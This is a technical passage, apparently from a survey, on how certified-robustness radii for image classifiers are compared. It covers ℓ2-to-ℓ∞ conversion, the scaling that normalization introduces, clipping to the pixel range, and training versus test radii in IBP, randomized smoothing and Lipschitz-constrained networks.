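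By this measure ℓ2 is the easier norm on both datasets, including MNIST, where the trained networks did far worse in ℓ2. The comparison is not conclusive, because the researchers built their sets from boxes for one norm and balls for the other, and a better search might find smaller figures for either. But it is further evidence that the poor ℓ2 scores on MNIST are due at least partly to the methods of 2018.

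A more recent network shows a difference in the same direction on CIFAR-10. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports a Lipschitz-constrained network with 70.6% certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255 and 68.8% accuracy under ℓ∞ attack at 2/255. Certified accuracy is a lower bound on robust accuracy and accuracy under attack is an upper bound, so this network's robust accuracy is at least 1.8 points lower at the ℓ∞ radius than at the ℓ2 radius.

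### Converting an ℓ2 radius to an ℓ∞ radius

For a perturbation δ of d values,

‖δ‖₂ ≤ √d · ‖δ‖∞.

For inputs with d dimensions, an ℓ2 certificate of radius ε implies an ℓ∞ certificate of radius ε/√d. Both radii must be in pixel space, because normalization rescales ℓ2 radii too. The implied ℓ∞ radius is much smaller than ε when d is large. To cover an ℓ∞ change of one grey level (1/255), an ℓ2 certificate needs a radius of 28/255 on MNIST, 55/255 on CIFAR-10, 111/255 on TinyImageNet and 388/255 (about 1.52) on 224 × 224 ImageNet images.

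The converted guarantee can still be good. *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) combined randomized smoothing with adversarial training and converted its ℓ2 results to ℓ∞ this way. An ℓ∞ radius of 2/255 on CIFAR-10 requires an ℓ2 radius of 0.435, at which the best network had a certified accuracy of 68.2% and a natural accuracy of 86.2%. This certified accuracy beat the methods designed for ℓ∞ at the time, including the 53.89% of Wong and colleagues, and also exceeds the 65.08% that Melis and colleagues reported in 2026. The comparison favours smoothing somewhat, because its guarantee holds only with high probability and Salman and colleagues chose the best of many networks, some of which had extra training data.

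The conversion is less successful at 8/255. *Boosting the Certified Robustness of L-infinity Distance Nets* (2021) puts the required ℓ2 radius at 1.739 and uses published smoothing results at 1.75, where certified accuracy was 24% to 25%. Gowal and colleagues had already reached 32.04% at 8/255 with interval bound propagation. At 16/255, smoothing did no better than random guessing (10%).

For Lipschitz-constrained networks, the most useful ℓ2 radius for an ℓ∞ comparison is 108/255, because dividing it by √3072 gives 1.95/255, just short of the standard ℓ∞ radius of 2/255. The network of Lai and colleagues has 42.5% certified accuracy at 108/255, so the conversion guarantees slightly less than that at 2/255 in ℓ∞. The ℓ∞ methods they list certify up to 62.7% at 2/255. Their own network's accuracy under attack at that radius was 68.8%, so it could be more robust than the networks from those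 methods, but this has not been proven. At 8/255 it is less robust than the best of them, because its accuracy under attack was 21.0% and the best listed ℓ∞ method certifies 35.3%.

### How 36/255 became the headline radius

Researchers working on Lipschitz-constrained networks adopted 36/255 and then added 72/255 and 108/255, two and three times that radius. Hu and colleagues compare their CIFAR-10 networks with eight earlier methods, published between 2021 and 2025, at all three radii. *An Adaptive Orthogonal Convolution Scheme for Efficient and Flexible CNN Architectures* (2025) uses 36/255 for both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. *LDLT ℒ-Lipschitz Network* (2025) adds a fourth radius, 255/255, which equals 1.

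The MNIST radius of 1.58 also remains in use. Brau and colleagues describe how researchers exploited flaws in a program that certifies Lipschitz networks. The program reported a network as robust at this radius on 98.42% of MNIST test images, but attacks within the radius succeeded on an even larger share.

At 36/255 on CIFAR-10, certified accuracy has risen from 51.96% for Wong and colleagues' single network to 61.4% for a 2021 method and 81.7% for Hu and colleagues' best network. The table gives scores from 2025 and 2026. "Generated images" means the training set also included pictures from an image-generating model.

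| Dataset | Source | Generated images | Natural accuracy | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Lai and colleagues | no | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | Hu and colleagues, 64 million parameters | no | 81.5% | 71.2% | 59.2% | 45.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | Lai and colleagues | yes | 87.2% | 78.3% | 67.4% | 54.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | Hu and colleagues, 512 million parameters | yes | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |
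| CIFAR-100 | Hu and colleagues, 512 million parameters | yes | 63.6% | 55.2% | 39.2% | 28.3% |
| TinyImageNet | Hu and colleagues, 256 million parameters | no | 45.5% | 35.0% | 25.9% | 18.0% |

Training with generated images raises the result of Lai and colleagues by 7.7 points at 36/255 and by 12.0 points at 108/255. Comparisons at any of these radii therefore need to separate networks trained with generated images from those trained without them.

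### The larger radii of randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing papers report results at round decimal radii. Salman and colleagues use 0.25 to 2.25 in steps of 0.25 for CIFAR-10, and 0.5 to 3.5 in steps of 0.5 for ImageNet. The smallest CIFAR-10 radius, 0.25, equals 63.75/255, which is nearly twice 36/255. By coincidence, it is also almost exactly the radius that Wong and colleagues would have obtained from their formula if they had included the colour channels and so counted all 3,072 input values.

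Cohen and colleagues illustrate a radius of 1.0 as a change of 255 grey levels in one pixel or 8 in each of a thousand pixels, which also leaves out the colour channels. These figures are 255 divided by the square root of the number of changed values, so they are right if only one colour value changes in each pixel. If all three change equally, the limit falls to 147 grey levels for one pixel, 47 for each of ten, 15 for each of a hundred and 5 for each of a thousand.

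Croce and Hein, who worked on certifying several norms at once, chose smaller ℓ2 radii: 0.3 on MNIST, less than a fifth of 1.58, and 0.1 on CIFAR-10, or 25.5/255. The next table lists the CIFAR-10 radii in order. The fourth column gives the radius of the largest ℓ∞ box inside each ball. The scores are the best that Hu and colleagues and Salman and colleagues each report for their own networks, all with extra data.

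| ℓ2 radius | In units of 1/255 | Used in | ℓ∞ radius it implies | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 25.5 | Croce and Hein | 0.46/255 | |
| 0.141 | 36 | Lipschitz networks | 0.65/255 | 81.7% |
| 0.25 | 63.75 | smoothing | 1.15/255 | 81% |
| 0.282 | 72 | Lipschitz networks | 1.30/255 | 68.6% |
| 0.424 | 108 | Lipschitz networks | 1.95/255 | 55.8% |
| 0.5 | 127.5 | smoothing | 2.30/255 | 63% |
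| 0.75 | 191.25 | smoothing | 3.45/255 | 52% |
| 1.0 | 255 | smoothing | 4.60/255 | 40% |

The main grids of the two families share no CIFAR-10 radius, but some results are still comparable. A network's certified accuracy never rises with the radius, so the smoothed network with 63% at 0.5 must have at least 63% at 108/255. That is more than the Lipschitz network's 55.8%, although the smoothing result is seven years older.

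Linear interpolation between the neighbouring Lipschitz scores gives roughly 72% at radius 0.25, about nine points below smoothing's 81%. The two methods look about equally good if only the headline numbers are compared, because the Lipschitz figure of 81.7% is for the smaller radius of 36/255.

Smoothing has advantages in this comparison that are unrelated to the radius. Salman and colleagues picked the best network for each radius, whereas the three Lipschitz scores come from a single network. Smoothing also gives only a statistical guarantee and takes far more computation.

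### The same radius at a higher resolution

A fixed ℓ2 radius covers smaller visible changes as a picture's resolution increases, whereas a fixed ℓ∞ radius allows the same change per pixel at any resolution. Replacing every pixel with a k × k block of copies enlarges a picture and its perturbation k times in each direction. The perturbation looks the same but has k² times as many values, so its ℓ2 length is k times as large.

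If a classifier for large images first averages every k × k block into one pixel, the ℓ2 length of any perturbation shrinks by a factor of at least k. A certificate of radius R on the smaller image therefore gives a certificate of radius kR on the original.

Cohen and colleagues make the corresponding argument about noise. They argue that a larger image stays recognizable under stronger noise, so smoothing can use a larger σ and certify a larger radius. This is because shrinking a 224 × 224 image to 56 × 56 by averaging pixels reduces noise of σ = 0.5 to σ = 0.125. They make this argument in response to a possible worry that certifying a given ℓ2 radius is "less impressive" at 224 × 224 pixels than at 56 × 56.

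CIFAR-10 photographs are 32 pixels wide and ImageNet photographs usually 224, so k is 7. A radius of 36/255 on CIFAR-10 therefore corresponds to 252/255 on ImageNet, which is very close to the smoothing radius of 1. A radius of 36/255 on ImageNet corresponds to only about 5/255 on CIFAR-10. These equivalents are rough because real ImageNet photographs contain fine detail that averaging would erase. The volume formula also gives a larger ℓ2 radius for ImageNet: 1.72 when d = 150,528 and the ℓ∞ radius is 2/255, or about twelve times 36/255.

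The reasoning behind 36/255 on CIFAR-10 does not support using that radius on ImageNet, where a radius near 1 would be the closer counterpart. At that radius, the best Lipschitz-constrained network of Hu and colleagues has a certified accuracy of 22.4%. In 2019, Cohen and colleagues reached 37% with smoothing and Salman and colleagues reached 45%, both on a sample of 500 test images.

Hu and colleagues report 41.2% for ImageNet at 36/255, which is a guarantee against much smaller changes. Spread evenly over a photograph, a perturbation of that length changes each value by less than a tenth of a grey level. In an image stored as whole grey levels, it can change at most 1,296 of the 150,528 values, less than 1%.

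## Radii in pixel space and in normalized space

The standard radii are pixel-space values, but most networks for colour photographs take normalized images as input. On CIFAR-10, normalization multiplies the distances between images by about four, so the radius must be multiplied by the same factor. A program that applies 8/255 directly to normalized CIFAR-10 images certifies changes of only about two grey levels instead of eight.

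### How a radius changes

Normalization replaces each value x by

u = (x − μ)/σ,

where μ is a mean and σ a standard deviation. If a perturbation adds δ to x, the change in u is

(x + δ − μ)/σ − (x − μ)/σ = δ/σ.

Subtracting the mean does not change distances, but dividing by σ does. A pixel radius ε becomes ε/σ in normalized space, and a normalized radius r corresponds to rσ in pixel space.

If all three colour channels share one σ, normalization divides the radius by σ in every norm, and the ball changes size but not shape. With σ = 0.225, an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 (0.031) becomes 0.139, and an ℓ2 radius of 36/255 (0.141) becomes 0.627.

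Most pipelines use a separate σ for each channel. *Always-Sparse Training by Growing Connections with Guided Stochastic Exploration* (2024) gives typical CIFAR-10 values of 0.247 for red, 0.243 for green and 0.262 for blue. An ℓ∞ cube in normalized space therefore corresponds to a box with unequal sides in pixel space. For a normalized radius of 8/255, the box allows changes of up to 1.98 grey levels in red, 1.94 in green and 2.10 in blue. If the image is stored as whole grey levels, a pixel can change by at most one level in red or green and two in blue.

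An ℓ2 ball of radius r in normalized space corresponds to an ellipsoid in pixel space, the set of perturbations with

Σ δᵢ²/σᵢ² ≤ r².

The ellipsoid is longest in the blue direction and shortest in the green. If a perturbation's Euclidean length is at most r·min σ, where min σ is the smallest of the three σ values, the sum above is at most r². So the certificate guarantees a pixel radius of r·min σ. It guarantees no larger radius, because a slightly longer perturbation that changes only green values lies outside the ellipsoid. The same formula gives the radius of the largest cube inside the ℓ∞ box.

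A single radius in normalized space must be ε/min σ to cover the whole pixel-space ball. For 8/255 on CIFAR-10, that is about 0.129. This radius lets blue values change by up to 8.6 grey levels instead of 8, which can slightly reduce certified accuracy. A verifier that accepts a separate radius for each channel avoids this.

When σ differs between channels, two perturbations of the same normalized length can have different lengths in pixel space, so there is no exact conversion between the two lengths. *Towards Robust, Locally Linear Deep Networks* (2019) reports a one-to-one mapping between normalized and original distances for its photographs, which is possible because it used σ = 0.225 in all three channels.

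### Different constants for the same dataset

The conversion factor depends on the code as well as the dataset. Cohen and colleagues divide CIFAR-10 images by 0.2023, 0.1994 and 0.2010, roughly a fifth less than the values above. These are probably averages of the standard deviation within each photograph, which leave out differences in brightness between photographs. Either set works for training, but converting the radius requires the set that the code uses.

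Another common choice is μ = σ = 0.5, which maps pixel values from the range 0 to 1 onto the range −1 to 1. *Tangma* (2025), a paper on activation functions, normalizes CIFAR-10 this way. The new range is twice as wide, so a given ε in normalized space allows half as large a change as the same ε in pixel space. A radius of 8/255 in pixel space therefore corresponds to 16/255 in normalized space.

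The next table gives the pixel radius that a certificate guarantees if someone applies a standard radius after normalization. All radii are in units of 1/255.

| Normalization | Smallest σ | 8 in ℓ∞ becomes | 2 in ℓ∞ becomes | 36 in ℓ2 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, values from 0 to 1 | 1 | 8 | 2 | 36 |
| Values from −1 to 1 | 0.5 | 4 | 1 | 18 |
| CIFAR-10, *Always-Sparse Training* | 0.243 | 1.94 | 0.49 | 8.7 |
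| CIFAR-10, one σ for all channels | 0.225 | 1.80 | 0.45 | 8.1 |
| CIFAR-10, Cohen and colleagues | 0.1994 | 1.60 | 0.40 | 7.2 |

In the last three rows, an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255 corresponds to less than half a grey level in pixel space, so the certificate covers no stored image except the original.

Some models rescale inputs that the data loader has already normalized. According to a reply in the forum thread *Question about inception v3 model*, the pre-trained weights of the image classifier Inception v3 are meant for inputs from −1 to 1, while the usual data loader in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, divides by standard deviations of about 0.225. The model therefore converts the loader's output to the format its weights need. For this model, a radius of "8/255" could mean a change of 8 grey levels in the original image if measured there, about 1.8 if measured after the loader,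 or 4 if measured after the model's own conversion.

### An error of a factor of three or four

The standard deviation σ of MNIST is about 0.308, so a radius of 0.3 applied after normalization is about 0.092 in pixel space, and 0.1 is about 0.031. On both MNIST and CIFAR-10, forgetting to convert the radius shrinks the larger, harder standard radius to slightly below the smaller one. The larger radius is three times the smaller on MNIST and four times on CIFAR-10, which is coincidentally close to 1/σ for each dataset (about 3.2 and 4).

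The IBP results of Gowal and colleagues show how much this matters:

| Dataset | Stated radius | Real radius after the error | Verified error at the stated radius | Verified error at the easier standard radius | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | about 2/255 | 67.96% | 49.98% | 17.98 points |
| MNIST | 0.3 | about 0.09 | 8.05% | 2.23% | 5.82 points |

The differences between competing methods are usually much smaller. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the network that Melis and colleagues trained in 2026 has a certified accuracy only 3.8 points higher than the 2018 network of Gowal and colleagues. Forgetting to convert the radius would raise the score by almost five times that difference.

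The CIFAR-10 estimate assumes that the error affects both training and testing, as it would if one variable in the code set both radii. If the error affects only testing, the network was still trained for 8/255, and its certified accuracy cannot exceed its natural accuracy. Gowal and colleagues' network has a natural accuracy of 49.49% and a certified accuracy of 32.04%, so in that case the error could add at most 17.45 points to the certified accuracy.

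If the error affects both, the natural accuracy can reveal it. Gowal and colleagues' network for 2/255 classifies 70.16% of unaltered images correctly, about 21 points more than their network for 8/255. A claimed certified accuracy of 50% at 8/255 would therefore be suspicious, especially with a natural accuracy of 70%. This check doesn't work on MNIST, because the two IBP networks have nearly the same natural accuracy (98.34% and 98.94%).

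Smaller mistakes can also change a score by more than the gap between two methods. IBP's score changes by roughly 3.0 points for each 1/255 of radius, so a one-point improvement is equivalent to changing the radius by a third of a grey level. If a program divides images by 0.20 but someone converts the radius with 0.25, a stated radius of 8/255 is actually 6.4/255, and the score rises by almost five points.

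Such an error can also reverse a ranking. Suppose method A certifies 32% of images at 8/255 and method B certifies 27%. If the code for B scales images from the range 0 to 1 to the range −1 to 1 but leaves the radius at 8/255, it tests B at 4/255 on the original scale. If B's certified accuracy rises three points for each grey level the radius shrinks, B would score about 39% and appear seven points better than A instead of five points worse.

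### Errors that hide an improvement

The opposite error is to convert the radius twice. Suppose a network begins with a normalization layer, so that it takes ordinary pixel values. If someone also divides the radius by σ = 0.25, the actual radius is 8/255 instead of the stated 2/255. A method as good as IBP would then score about 32% instead of 50%. Even a new method ten points better than IBP at 2/255 would probably look worse.

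For a stated radius of 8/255, the real radius would be 32/255. This exceeds the limit of about 27/255 that follows from Yang and colleagues' measurements, so no classifier could have correct certificates for every training image.

Researchers are probably more likely to catch this error than the one that inflates a new method's score. They have a reason to search their code when the new method scores 18 points below an old one, but they may publish a score 18 points above it without looking for a mistake.

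Misreading the radius used for a competing method can also hide an improvement. The code for the ℓ2 experiments of Wong and colleagues sets the radius to 0.628 in normalized units, which corresponds to 36/255 in pixel space. Someone who mistook 0.628 for a pixel radius and tried to match it would test a new method at 160/255, which is 4.4 times the radius Wong and colleagues used.

### Normalization in bound-based code

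In interval bound propagation (IBP), normalization is a linear layer with weights 1/σ and offsets −μ/σ. It maps a box with half-width ε to a box with half-width ε/σ. This step doesn't loosen the bounds, because each output depends on only one input. A program can therefore keep the radius in pixel units, as long as normalization is part of the network. *Interval bound propagation pytorch*, an independent implementation of IBP, defines a normalization module of this kind.

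The other approach is to normalize the images first and pass the verifier a converted radius. This works equally well, but the verifier cannot check that the radius was converted, and the same call with the same radius can be correct for one dataset but wrong for another.

Wong and colleagues took this approach for CIFAR-10. Their paper describes the optimizer, the batch size and the training schedule, but not the normalization. The missing details are in the appendix of Cohen and colleagues, who tested the released networks. The images had means of 0.485, 0.456 and 0.406 subtracted, and every channel was divided by 0.225. (The means are the usual ones for ImageNet, not CIFAR-10. This does not affect the radius.)

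The same appendix lists the ℓ2 radii with which Wong and colleagues trained the three networks, and these show that the conversion was correct:

| Radius in the code | Multiplied by 0.225 | In units of 1/255 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.157 | 0.0353 | 9.0 |
| 0.628 | 0.1413 | 36.0 |
| 2.51 | 0.5648 | 144.0 |

The middle radius matches the published 36/255 to within 0.1%, and the other two are a quarter of it and four times it. Without the conversion to normalized space, the code would contain 0.141 instead. The ℓ∞ experiments probably used the same conversion, in which case 2/255 would appear in the code as about 0.035 and 8/255 as about 0.139.

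*Provably robust neural networks*, the documentation for Wong and Kolter's code (2017), describes a training function that takes the network, the images and a radius ε, but does not mention normalization, so users get little help with the units of ε. After normalization, a single ε can describe a pixel-space cube exactly only if all channels share one σ, which may be why Wong and Kolter used 0.225 for all three. The documentation also calls ε an "l1 radius", although the method bounds ℓ∞ changes. The ℓ1 norm, the sum of the absolute values, appears in the formula for the bound, not in the definition of the perturbation.

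At least one user seems to have asked about the radius. Ecosyste.ms' *locuslab/convex_adversarial issues and pull requests*, a public index of questions about this code, lists one titled "epsilon in CIFAR10", still open with two comments. The radii in the table above suggest that the published results are right, and the title is not evidence against them. But anyone who downloads the 8/255 network and runs it on normalized images with ε = 0.031 will test it at 1.8/255 and get a score that is too good.

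Batch normalization does not create this problem, because it rescales values inside the network and leaves the input radius unchanged. Its mean and variance are fixed during testing, so Wong and colleagues treat it as one more linear layer when they compute the bounds. They found that it made the bounds looser, because it moves values closer to zero, where the bounds for ReLUs are weakest.

### Adding noise before normalization

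In randomized smoothing, the certified radius is s·Φ⁻¹(p), where s is the standard deviation of the noise and p is the probability of the top class. This radius has the same units as the noise. If the program adds the noise to normalized images, the radius is in normalized units, and the guaranteed radius in pixel space is only s·Φ⁻¹(p)·min σ, where min σ is the smallest channel standard deviation used in normalization.

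With s = 0.25 and p = 0.9, the formula gives a radius of 0.320. This is also the pixel radius if the program added the noise before normalizing. If it normalized first, using Cohen and colleagues' constants for CIFAR-10, the pixel radius is 0.064.

Whether noise is added before or after normalization also changes how hard the classification task is. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.25 equals 64 grey levels when added in pixel space, but only about 13 grey levels of the original image when added after normalization. In the second case the network's input is much clearer, so p tends to be higher. If the resulting radius is not converted to pixel units, it is too large, and it also comes from an easier task.

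Cohen and colleagues add the noise before normalizing the image, and make normalization the first layer of the network. They say they did this to get radii in the original image coordinates. *Consistency Regularization for Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers* follows them and calls the order "an important practical point". For MNIST, the paper only rescales pixel values to the range 0 to 1, so the order does not matter.

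That paper's CIFAR-10 results give a rough estimate of the error the wrong order would cause. With ordinary noise training at s = 0.25, the smoothed classifier had 76.6% accuracy at radius 0 and 61.2% certified accuracy at radius 0.25. A radius of 0.25 measured after normalization is only about 0.05 in pixel space, where linear interpolation gives a certified accuracy of about 73.5%. Reporting that figure as the accuracy at 0.25 would overstate certified accuracy by about 12 points, not counting any benefit from the weaker noise. The paper's new training method raised certified accuracy at 0.25 by about half that amount, from 61.2% to 67.6%.

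Cohen and colleagues usually added noise before normalizing the images, but they reversed the order when they compared smoothing with other methods, because the other methods' networks expected normalized images. In the comparison with Wong and colleagues, they used noise of 0.6, which is 0.135 in pixel space. A radius of 1 in the plot of that comparison therefore corresponds to 0.225, or 57/255, in pixel space, while a radius of 1 in their main CIFAR-10 results is 1 in pixel space. The plot's caption does not mention the difference.

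The comparison is still fair because both methods' radii are in the same units and one σ applies to all channels. Converting the plot to pixel space would divide every radius by 4.4 without changing which curve is higher at any point. The units become a problem only if someone copies a value from this plot into a table of other results.

They do warn elsewhere that some CIFAR-10 radii, used in a comparison with a method by Zhang and colleagues, are not comparable with those in the rest of the paper. According to the appendix, the only preprocessing for that comparison was to subtract 0.5 from each pixel. Subtracting the same value from every pixel does not change the distance between two images, so this step would not have changed any radius, and the comparison does not seem to need the warning.

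### Lipschitz-constrained networks

If a Lipschitz-constrained network takes normalized images, its constant L applies to distances in normalized space. Two images at distance D in pixel space can be as far as D/min σ apart after normalization, so the constant for the complete classifier, from pixels to scores, is

L / min σ.

With σ = 0.243 for the green channel, a network with L = 1 in normalized space has a Lipschitz constant of about 4.1 in pixel space. An image whose top class leads by 0.3 has a radius of 54/255 in normalized space, so it appears to pass the test at 36/255. It actually fails, because its radius in pixel space is only 13/255.

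Leaving out the factor would be a serious error for a whole test set too. For the larger CIFAR-10 network that Hu and colleagues trained without extra data, a stated radius of 36/255 would really be 8.7/255, where linear interpolation puts the certified accuracy at about 82% instead of 73.2%. The error would add about nine points, more than three times the network's lead over the best earlier result. (There is no sign that Hu and colleagues made it. Their figures serve here only to show its size.)

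Dividing by the smallest σ is safe but slightly pessimistic, because it assumes that the whole perturbation is in one channel and that the network is most sensitive there. Merging normalization into the first layer can give a better bound. If that layer has weights W, the merged layer has weights W·diag(1/σ), where diag(1/σ) is a diagonal matrix containing 1/σ for each input value. The merged layer's largest stretching factor is at most that of W divided by min σ, and it may be smaller. On CIFAR-10 the gain is at most about 8%, because the largest σ is only about 8% larger than the smallest.

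Different preprocessing also makes Lipschitz constants hard to compare between datasets. *Parseval Networks* (2017), an early design that constrains the Lipschitz constant, normalizes CIFAR images by the mean and standard deviation of their channels but only divides SVHN pixels by 255. With the same Lipschitz constant and the same margin between the top two class scores on both datasets, the pixel radius would be about four times as large on SVHN.

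*Parseval Networks* describes normalizing every image with the mean and standard deviation of "its" channels, which could mean the statistics of that image alone. In that case, σ and the conversion factor would vary from image to image. A perturbation would also change σ itself, so a fixed factor would no longer give a strict guarantee.

### Whether published results contain the error

No one seems to have published a correction to a certified result because of a normalization mistake. This is only weak evidence that such mistakes are rare, because a paper with the error would read the same as a correct one, including the statement "ε = 8/255". If the paper omits its preprocessing, readers can't tell whether it contains the error.

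Anyone with the network can check a claimed pixel-space radius of 8/255 by attacking the network in pixel space. The attack should take images with values from 0 to 1, change each value by at most 8/255 and only then normalize them. A valid certificate rules out any successful attack within its radius, so one success on an image with a deterministic certificate refutes the claim. The attack has to be independent of the original code, because if it reuses the verifier's unconverted radius, it will search the same small ball and find nothing.

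If the network is unavailable, the best evidence is the radius in the training script. A radius of 0.139 with σ = 0.225 indicates a correct conversion from 8/255. A radius of 0.031, which is 8/255 unconverted, is correct only if the network normalizes its own inputs.

### Cutting off the ball at the valid pixel range

Cutting off the box x ± ε at the ends of the valid pixel range replaces each interval by

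[max(0, x − ε), min(1, x + ε)].

At ε = 0.3, this has the following effect:

| Pixel value | Interval without the cut-off | Interval with the cut-off | Reduction in width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (black) | −0.3 to 0.3 | 0 to 0.3 | 50% |
| 0.1 | −0.2 to 0.4 | 0 to 0.4 | 33% |
| 0.5 (grey) | 0.2 to 0.8 | 0.2 to 0.8 | none |
| 1 (white) | 0.7 to 1.3 | 0.7 to 1 | 50% |

About four in five MNIST pixels are exactly 0, and cutting off the perturbation interval at the limits of the valid pixel range halves it for each of them. This reduces the total interval width over all pixels by at least 40%. The reduction is much smaller for CIFAR-10. At a radius of 8/255, the cut-off affects only values below 8 or above 247 on the scale from 0 to 255, which are 16 of the 256 possible levels. At a radius of 0.3, it affects 154.

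How much the cut-off helps a verifier depends on the weights. Suppose a unit in the first layer adds ten black pixels and subtracts ten others. IBP bounds its value between −6 and 6 without the cut-off, and between −3 and 3 with it, so the interval passed to the next step is half as wide. If the unit adds all twenty pixels instead, the cut-off changes the bounds from −6 and 6 to 0 and 6. This makes no difference when a ReLU with no offset follows, because the ReLU replaces negative values with zero anyway.

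Networks can also learn to ignore the impossible values. Many MNIST networks trained at 0.3 threshold their inputs, and a threshold that maps everything from 0 to 0.3 to zero will usually do the same to everything from −0.3 to 0. For such a network the cut-off makes little difference. It is even possible to build the cut-off into any network by putting two ReLUs in front of it:

c(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − ReLU(x)).

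The added operation leaves values between 0 and 1 unchanged, sets negative values to 0 and sets values above 1 to 1. Interval bound propagation (IBP) computes the operation's output interval exactly, so a verifier without a cut-off gets the same bounds for the extended network as a verifier with a cut-off gets for the original network. Natural accuracy stays the same.

Like Gowal and colleagues, Wong and colleagues start their algorithm from the bounds x − ε and x + ε without clipping them to the valid pixel range. Their theory would allow clipping, since it also covers input sets other than norm balls. Wong and Kolter's documentation lists an option, off by default, to restrict inputs to the range from 0 to 1.

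This option is safe only for images in pixel space. After normalization, the valid range runs from −μ/σ to (1 − μ)/σ, which is about −2.16 to 2.29 for the red channel with the constants Wong and colleagues used on CIFAR-10. Restricting normalized values to the range from 0 to 1 would exclude every red value below the mean and many of the brightest ones. The verifier would leave out most of the perturbations it should cover, and its certificates would be invalid.

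The results of Gowal and colleagues put an upper limit on how much the cut-off could raise an existing network's certified accuracy. At a radius of 0.3 on MNIST, attacks succeeded on 6.12% of images and the verified error was 8.05%. Attacks usually keep pixel values in the valid range. If these attacks did, the successful ones would still work with the cut-off, so the cut-off could raise that network's certified accuracy by at most 1.93 points. The corresponding limit is 0.76 points for a network that Gowal and colleagues trained with the method of Wong and colleagues. Using the cut-off during training might have a larger effect, because it would produce a different network.

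Cutting off the part of the ball outside the valid range does not affect the usual certificates for smoothing and Lipschitz-constrained networks, because neither formula for the radius depends on how much of the ball is cut off.

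## Training at one radius and testing at another

The best MNIST results for IBP at test radii of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 all come from networks trained at a larger radius. Their certificates are still valid because a verifier checks the finished network at the test radius, and its proof doesn't depend on how the network was trained.

The training radius matters when comparing methods. On MNIST at a test radius of 0.1, changing it can alter a network's score by more than the difference between two competing methods.

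### How the training radius enters the loss

A network learns by reducing a loss, a number that measures how badly it does on the training images. The loss that Gowal and colleagues use for IBP is

L = κ · ℓ(z, y) + (1 − κ) · ℓ(ẑ(ε), y),

where y is the correct class and ℓ is the cross-entropy, a standard penalty for giving the correct class too low a score. The first term uses z, the scores for the unaltered image. The second uses ẑ(ε), a pessimistic set of scores for the box of radius ε: the lower bound for the correct class and the upper bounds for all the others. The weight κ starts at 1 and falls during training, so the second term gradually gains influence.

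The radius also changes during training, so "training radius" means its final value. On MNIST, the radius stays at zero for the first 2,000 steps, rises steadily over the next 10,000 and keeps its final value for the remaining 48,000. Without this slow start, no network trained at 0.4 exceeded 11.35% accuracy, which is the share of test images that show the digit 1. On CIFAR-10, the rise takes up half of all training steps.

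A linear classifier with two classes shows why a larger training radius might help. Let m = w·x + b be the correct class's lead over the other class. A perturbation of size ε can reduce this lead by at most ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. The worst-case lead is therefore m − ε‖w‖₁. With a training radius of 0.2, the loss depends on

m − 0.2‖w‖₁ = (m − 0.1‖w‖₁) − 0.1‖w‖₁.

The part in brackets is the worst-case lead at a test radius of 0.1. The rest acts as an additional penalty on large weights.

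Suppose ‖w‖₁ is 5 and a training image has a lead of 1.2. Its worst-case lead is 0.2 at radius 0.2 and 0.7 at radius 0.1. A similar test image with a lead of 0.8 would have worst-case leads of −0.2 and 0.3, so it would fail at radius 0.2 but pass at 0.1. Training at the larger radius therefore allows test images to be somewhat harder than training images. Deep networks have no such exact formula, but the same reasoning applies loosely.

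### IBP on MNIST

Gowal and colleagues trained networks at 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 with IBP, with the method of Wong and colleagues, and with adversarial training. For each test radius, their results table lists the network with the lowest verified error and its training radius:

| Test radius | IBP: training radius | IBP: verified error | Wong and colleagues' method: training radius | Wong and colleagues' method: verified error |
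|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 2.23% | 0.1 | 3.01% |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 4.48% | 0.2 | 7.27% |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 8.05% | 0.3 | 26.92% |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 14.88% | – | – |

(The figures for Wong and colleagues' method are for the networks that Gowal and colleagues retrained.)

The IBP entries at 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 have the same training radius and the same natural error, 1.66%, so they evidently come from one network tested at three radii. The three results are therefore not independent, so if that network turned out unusually well, all three entries benefited.

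The training radius of 0.4 is also the largest that Gowal and colleagues tried. Since it gave the best results at three test radii, a larger value might have done better, although there is little room to increase it because the boxes around all images overlap at 0.5.

Training at the larger radius slightly lowers natural accuracy. The IBP network trained at 0.2 misclassifies 1.06% of unaltered digits, compared with 1.66% for the network trained at 0.4. A user who needs a guarantee only at 0.1 would have no reason to choose the one trained at 0.4.

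Adversarial training also did best when the training radius was larger than the test radius, with 0.2 best for tests at 0.1 and 0.4 best for tests at 0.2 and 0.3. The method of Wong and colleagues was trained at the same four radii, but it did best at each test radius when trained at exactly that radius. Gowal and colleagues therefore did not handicap this baseline by training it at a smaller radius than IBP, since larger radii gave worse results.

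### How much of IBP's lead remains at equal radii

Gowal and colleagues plot the networks with other training radii as faint curves but do not list their scores. A rough substitute comes from a later paper, *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks*, in which Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019) trained 18 MNIST architectures (ten small, eight medium) with IBP, using the test radius as the training radius. The next table compares the best of these 18 with the results above. A positive lead means IBP has the lower verified error.

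| Test radius | Wong and colleagues' method | IBP, as published | IBP, trained at the test radius | Published lead | Lead at equal radii |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.01% | 2.23% | 4.79% | 0.78 points | −1.78 points |
| 0.2 | 7.27% | 4.48% | 6.84% | 2.79 points | 0.43 points |
| 0.3 | 26.92% | 8.05% | 9.96% | 18.87 points | 16.96 points |

The larger training radius accounts for all of IBP's lead at a test radius of 0.1, most of it at 0.2, and about 10% of it at 0.3. IBP itself therefore produces most of the lead at 0.3, but it leads at 0.1 only when combined with a well-chosen training radius.

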